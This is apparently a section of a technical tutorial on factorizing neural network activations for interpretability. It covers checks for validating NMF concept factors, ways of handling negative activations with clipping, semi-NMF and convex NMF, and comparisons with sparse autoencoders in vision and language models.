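| Background taken for a part | The heat map lies mostly outside the object | Replace the background and recompute the coefficients |
| Duplicate factors | Two directions are nearly the same, or two heat maps cover the same places | Merge the two and see how little the error rises |
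| Unrelated things in one factor | The strongest crops fall into separate groups, and people give different names | Factorize those crops again |
| Heat map wider than the part | The map covers the whole object or its surroundings | Cover the part, then an equal area next to it |
| Name fits only the top examples | Crops with moderate coefficients show something else | Ask people to apply the name to new crops |

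For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found the engine and the blade, but also a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Such background factors are not necessarily mistakes, since these things do recur in the pictures, but the network may not need them to recognize a chain saw. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St. Bernards, which may be important for describing the activations but not for recognizing the dog.

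Heat maps that are too wide often come from the coarse grid, but the calculation can also cause them. Mikriukov and colleagues compute theirs as the dot product of each direction with the activations, which ignores the overlap between directions. With the ear direction (2, 1, 0), the dot product is 5 at an ear, (2, 1, 0), and 1 at a trunk, (0, 1, 3), because both use the second channel. The ear's map therefore shows the trunk at a fifth of full strength. Non-negative least squares correctly gives the ear a coefficient of zero at the trunk.

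A factor can also be coherent without reflecting anything the network has learned. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights and found that the "chain saw" factors mostly grouped crops by colour. Reassuringly, these factors were very different from those of the trained network. But because an untrained network can still group similar pictures, top examples alone are not enough to show that a factor for "green" or "bright sky" reflects something the network has learned.

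### Removing a factor

The removal test sets one factor's coefficients to zero and runs the rest of the network on the new reconstruction. The effect of removing the factor is the difference between this output and the output for the full reconstruction. Using the output for the original activations as the baseline would also include the effect of the factorization's reconstruction error.

At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the class score is a sum over concepts, so removing one lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution. The removal test is more informative at earlier layers, or when it measures how many predictions change and which classes replace the original one.

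The effect of removing a factor should also be specific. Removing almost any large factor will lower some scores, so the user should compare the effect with that of removing other factors of similar size. The buzzsaw direction in CoinRun passed this kind of test, since removing it made the agent lose to buzzsaws much more often but hardly changed how often it lost to enemies.

Removing the direction shows that the network uses it, but not that its name is right. To test the name, the user has to change the picture. If covering the elephants' trunks lowers the coefficient much more than covering an equal area of leg, the name "trunk" is probably right.

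### A checklist for accepting a factor

1. Repeat the factorization with at least five random starts, and on random halves of the pictures. The factor should recur much more closely than factors from unrelated classes match each other.
2. Compare its direction and heat maps with those of the other factors to rule out a duplicate.
3. Compute the coefficients for new pictures, and look at crops with high, moderate and very low values before choosing a name.
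4. Give the name to someone who hasn't seen the factor, and ask which of 20 new crops contain it. Include moderate cases. A person who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.
5. Cover the named part in several pictures, then an equal area elsewhere. The coefficient should fall mainly in the first case.
6. Set the factor's coefficients to zero and measure the change in the output, compared with removing other factors of similar size.

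A factor that passes the first three checks and the last but has no name that works is still part of how the network operates. It should stay in the factorization with a label such as "unnamed 4", because deleting it would change the reconstruction and a forced name would mislead readers. A factor that has a good name but makes no difference when removed describes the pictures but doesn't explain the decision. When publishing the results, a user should also report how many factors failed, since five convincing concepts out of six mean more than five out of 25.

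## Networks whose activations can be negative

Plain NMF needs a matrix A with no negative entries. Rectification guarantees this, but many newer networks don't rectify. For example, the convolutional networks ConvNeXt (2022) and EfficientNet use the activation functions GELU and SiLU, respectively. Both functions resemble ReLU for large inputs but fall slightly below zero for negative ones, to a minimum of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

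The slight dip below zero in activation functions such as GELU and SiLU is less of a problem than the negative values at block outputs, where people usually read activations. A ConvNeXt block adds the output of a linear layer to the block's input, and an EfficientNet block ends in a convolution with no activation function after it, so nothing limits how negative their outputs can be. The same is true of transformer blocks, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Even VGG-19 and ResNet-50 have values of both signs between a convolution and the ReLU that follows it.

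### Checking a layer

To check a layer, the user can run a few hundred pictures through the network and look at the smallest activation. If it is negative, the next step is to measure how much of the squared activation is in negative entries:

N = ‖min(A, 0)‖² / ‖A‖².

Directly after a GELU unit, N is often small. For activations spread evenly around zero, it is about one half.

Two programming details can make a check for negative values misleading. The ReLU layers of VGG-19 in torchvision overwrite their input to save memory, so if a program saves a convolution's output without copying it, the saved values may already be rectified. Conversely, subtracting each channel's average, a common preprocessing step, creates negative entries even in a rectified layer.

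### What clipping discards

Scikit-learn's NMF raises an error if A has negative entries. The quickest fix is to clip them, which means replacing them with zero. Suppose a position has the activations (3, −4, 1). Clipping gives (3, 0, 1), which loses 16 of the 26 units of squared activation, or 62%. It also makes the position identical to one whose original activations were (3, 0, 1). A later layer with the weights (1, −1, 0) would compute 7 for the first position and 3 for the second before clipping, but 3 for both afterward.

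Mikriukov and colleagues include clipping in their definition of NMF when they study adversarial attacks. Clipping makes no difference in four of their five networks because the chosen layers already end in ReLU. The fifth, MobileNetV3, uses an activation function that never goes below −0.375, which limits how much clipping can remove. Clipping matters more when they factorize the increases in activation that an attack causes, because a channel that the attack switches off cannot appear in any factor.

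Adding a constant to every entry so that the smallest becomes zero loses no information, but it moves the data away from the boundary of the non-negative orthant. Donoho and Stodden showed that this makes the factors less well determined.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations because they can be negative, and warns that preprocessing may distort them. This is right for most transformer layers but not for rectified convolutional layers, whose activations are never negative.

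### Semi-NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, proposed two replacements for NMF that accept data of either sign. The first, semi-NMF, minimizes the same squared error ‖A − HW‖² and keeps the coefficients H non-negative, but lets the directions W have entries of any sign. They derived it from k-means, whose cluster centres can also have negative entries, by letting each position belong to several clusters in any non-negative amounts.

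The algorithm again alternates between the two matrices. With H fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best directions in one step:

W = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀA.

With W fixed, finding H is a non-negative least squares problem. Ding and colleagues used multiplicative updates for it, but Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, recommend updating one factor's coefficients at a time, as HALS does.

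Part of the additivity argument still holds for semi-NMF. The amount of each factor is zero or positive, so each heat map has one sign, and the opposite of a factor needs no separate interpretation. But factors can now cancel within a channel. For example, the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 3) add up to (2, 0, 3), where the second channel is zero although both factors use it. Semi-NMF therefore lacks plain NMF's pressure towards factors that represent parts.

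The remaining constraint is weak. Gillis and Kumar prove that any factorization with k factors, whatever its signs, can be rewritten as a semi-NMF with k + 1. If PCA describes a position as 2W₁ − 3W₂, we can add a third direction, W₃ = −W₁ − W₂. The three directions sum to zero, so adding 3 to every coefficient changes nothing, and the position also equals 5W₁ + 0W₂ + 3W₃. The third heat map would mark every position where PCA had a negative coefficient, regardless of what the picture shows there.

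On non-negative data, semi-NMF usually doesn't need the extra factor. It fits as well as the best unconstrained factorization with the same k unless the positions fall into groups that have no active channels in common. Plain NMF is therefore the better choice for a rectified layer, because semi-NMF would give up the constraint that makes the factors interpretable.

The same result bears on an example by Ding and colleagues, who fitted two factors to seven data points of mixed sign. The residual was 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, which has no sign constraint, and 0.27944 for semi-NMF. They conclude that semi-NMF adds interpretability without losing accuracy, but the near-tie could equally mean that the constraint barely restricts the solution.

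Gillis and Kumar prove that finding the best semi-NMF solution is NP-hard even with a single factor, unlike in plain NMF, and that for some matrices no best solution exists. Semi-NMF also needs further assumptions to have a unique solution. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in a related method that also allows a constant offset. Roughly, the factors must occur in enough different combinations for the data to fill out a box-like region.

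Splitting each channel into two, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, can again discourage factors from cancelling each other. Hilton and colleagues mentioned this layout for attributions. The position (3, −4, 1) becomes (3, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0), which doubles the number of columns but discards nothing, and ordinary NMF in scikit-learn can factorize the wider matrix. If P and N are the two halves of its directions, then A ≈ H(P − N), which is a semi-NMF. But if one factor adds 1 to a channel whose activation is 0 and another subtracts 1, the wider matrix has an error in both halves, whereas the two contributions would cancel without error in the original matrix.

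### Convex NMF

The second replacement, convex NMF, builds every direction from the data. Each row of W is a weighted average of rows of A, with non-negative weights that add up to 1:

A ≈ HW, with W = QA,

where Q holds the weights. The user can therefore trace each direction back to particular positions in particular pictures. The reconstruction is also a non-negative mix of activations the network really produced, which keeps it from pointing in directions that never occur.

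If A is non-negative, so is any average of its rows. Convex NMF on a rectified layer is therefore a stricter form of plain NMF, and the whole additivity argument holds. When the data has both signs, positive and negative values can still cancel within the averages. For example, the average of (3, −4, 1) and (3, 4, 1) is (3, 0, 1), so the second channel seems to play no role in this direction although it is strongly active at both positions.

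Convex NMF's stricter rule can exclude the correct directions even when the data are non-negative. Each direction must be a weighted average of the positions, so it can't isolate a part better than the purest position does. For example, ear and trunk occur together at both (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6). Plain NMF at least permits the correct directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), but convex NMF doesn't, because neither is a weighted average of those two rows.

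In the example by Ding and colleagues, convex NMF had a residual of 0.309, about 10% above semi-NMF's. Its directions were 0.08 from the k-means centres, compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF, and nearly every data point had only one large coefficient. Convex NMF therefore behaves more like clustering. Their algorithm compares every row of A with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rows.

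### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work on such networks uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, usually one linear layer followed by a function that sets most results to zero, computes the coefficients from the activations. The decoder multiplies the coefficients by a learned dictionary of directions to reconstruct the activations. Gradient descent trains both parts on small batches, so the whole matrix A never has to fit in memory. The dictionary often has several times as many directions as the layer has channels.

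| Method | Coefficients | Directions | Can factors cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | No |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Any sign | Yes |
| Convex NMF | Non-negative | Averages of data rows | Only if the data have both signs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative, mostly zero | Any sign | Yes |

A sparse autoencoder has the same sign constraints as semi-NMF, but its coefficients are sparse, and it computes them with one fixed formula instead of solving a least squares problem for each position.

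*Archetypal SAE* compares autoencoders with classical factorization on ConvNeXt and three vision transformers (DINO, SigLIP and ViT). Plain NMF could not be used on every network, so the classical methods were semi-NMF and convex NMF. The training set of about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures gave over 250 million positions for DINOv2, and the autoencoders trained for up to 50 passes through the data. At equal sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations better on every network, but their results varied more between runs.

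The table gives the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 directions and 90% of the coefficients at zero. Agreement is the average cosine between matched directions from different runs. The TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, the JumpReLU autoencoder removes coefficients below a learned threshold, and the basic autoencoder penalizes the sum of the coefficients.

| Method | Variance explained | Agreement |
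|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which builds its directions from averages of 32,000 k-means centres, much as convex NMF does, but allows small deviations. It seems to combine the advantages of both sides, but Brzozowski and Chung later traced its high agreement to a shared starting point.

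Semi-NMF's low reconstruction score must come from how the experiment fitted it. The experiment used gradient descent with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which shrinks the useful coefficients along with the rest. The sign rules cannot be the cause, because the TopK autoencoder's coefficients and directions already satisfy them, so the best semi-NMF with the same sparsity would explain at least 89.5% of the variance. For convex NMF, the stricter rule for directions may account for part of its gap with the TopK autoencoder.

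The paper interprets an average agreement of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. The average can't show this, because it would be the same if every direction had a counterpart with a cosine of 0.54.

The classical dictionaries also contain near-duplicate directions. Both have at least one pair with a cosine of 0.999. In each, one shared component accounts for 15% to 19% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with under 1% for TopK. Similar directions are easier to match between runs, but the shared component alone explains little of the agreement, because matching the semi-NMF directions at random would give an average of at most about 0.19.

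Better reconstruction did not mean better recovery of known objects. In another test, the researchers made 12 sets of collages, with each collage showing four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and checked whether single factors could predict which objects were present. Semi-NMF was right 83% to 84% of the time on the four networks tested, compared with 81% to 83% for the TopK autoencoder and 76% for Convex NMF. These scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with 20. The archetypal autoencoders reached about 95%.

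The collage test included ResNet-50, which has rectified layers, but the researchers standardized the activations and did not test plain NMF. The study therefore doesn't show how plain NMF compares with an autoencoder on rectified layers, the kind that suits NMF.

### Neurons in language models

Semi-NMF also works outside vision. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025, ACL 2026), Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied it to the MLP layers of language models, whose neurons can have negative activations. They used 100 to 400 factors and kept only the largest weights in each, so every factor is a small group of neurons.

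To test the factors, they amplified one at a time while Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 continued the words "I think that". Another language model then rated how clearly the text expressed the factor's concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF's factors steered the text better than autoencoder features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. Some of the autoencoders had the same training data and number of features as semi-NMF, so the choice of texts doesn't explain the advantage. Semi-NMF was about as good at detecting concepts in a text as much larger public autoencoders.

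A single neuron can belong to several factors, as a channel can in an image network. In GPT-2, for example, the factors for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core made all seven names more likely, while amplifying the neurons found only in Thursday's factor favoured "Thursday" over the other days.

This is good evidence that factorization also works on signed activations, at least with a few hundred factors. Shafran and colleagues did not test 500 or more. They tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result, so the test doesn't show that a factor's sign is meaningful.

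### When plain NMF is still the better choice

An autoencoder is impractical for a rectified convolutional layer when there are only a few pictures. One picture gives 100,352 activations in VGG-19's last convolutional layer, but an autoencoder with 2,000 directions would have to learn over a million dictionary entries. NMF with three to 25 factors needs no training run, gives few enough factors for a person to inspect them all, and fully prevents the factors from cancelling each other.

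An autoencoder is better for cataloguing everything a layer represents across many classes, provided that the user trains it several times and relies only on the directions that recur. For a small study of ConvNeXt or a transformer, semi-NMF or NMF with separate positive and negative channels is a better start. Clipping is acceptable if N is only a percent or two and replacing the original activations with the clipped ones hardly changes the network's output. The second condition is necessary because a later layer may give large weights to small negative values.
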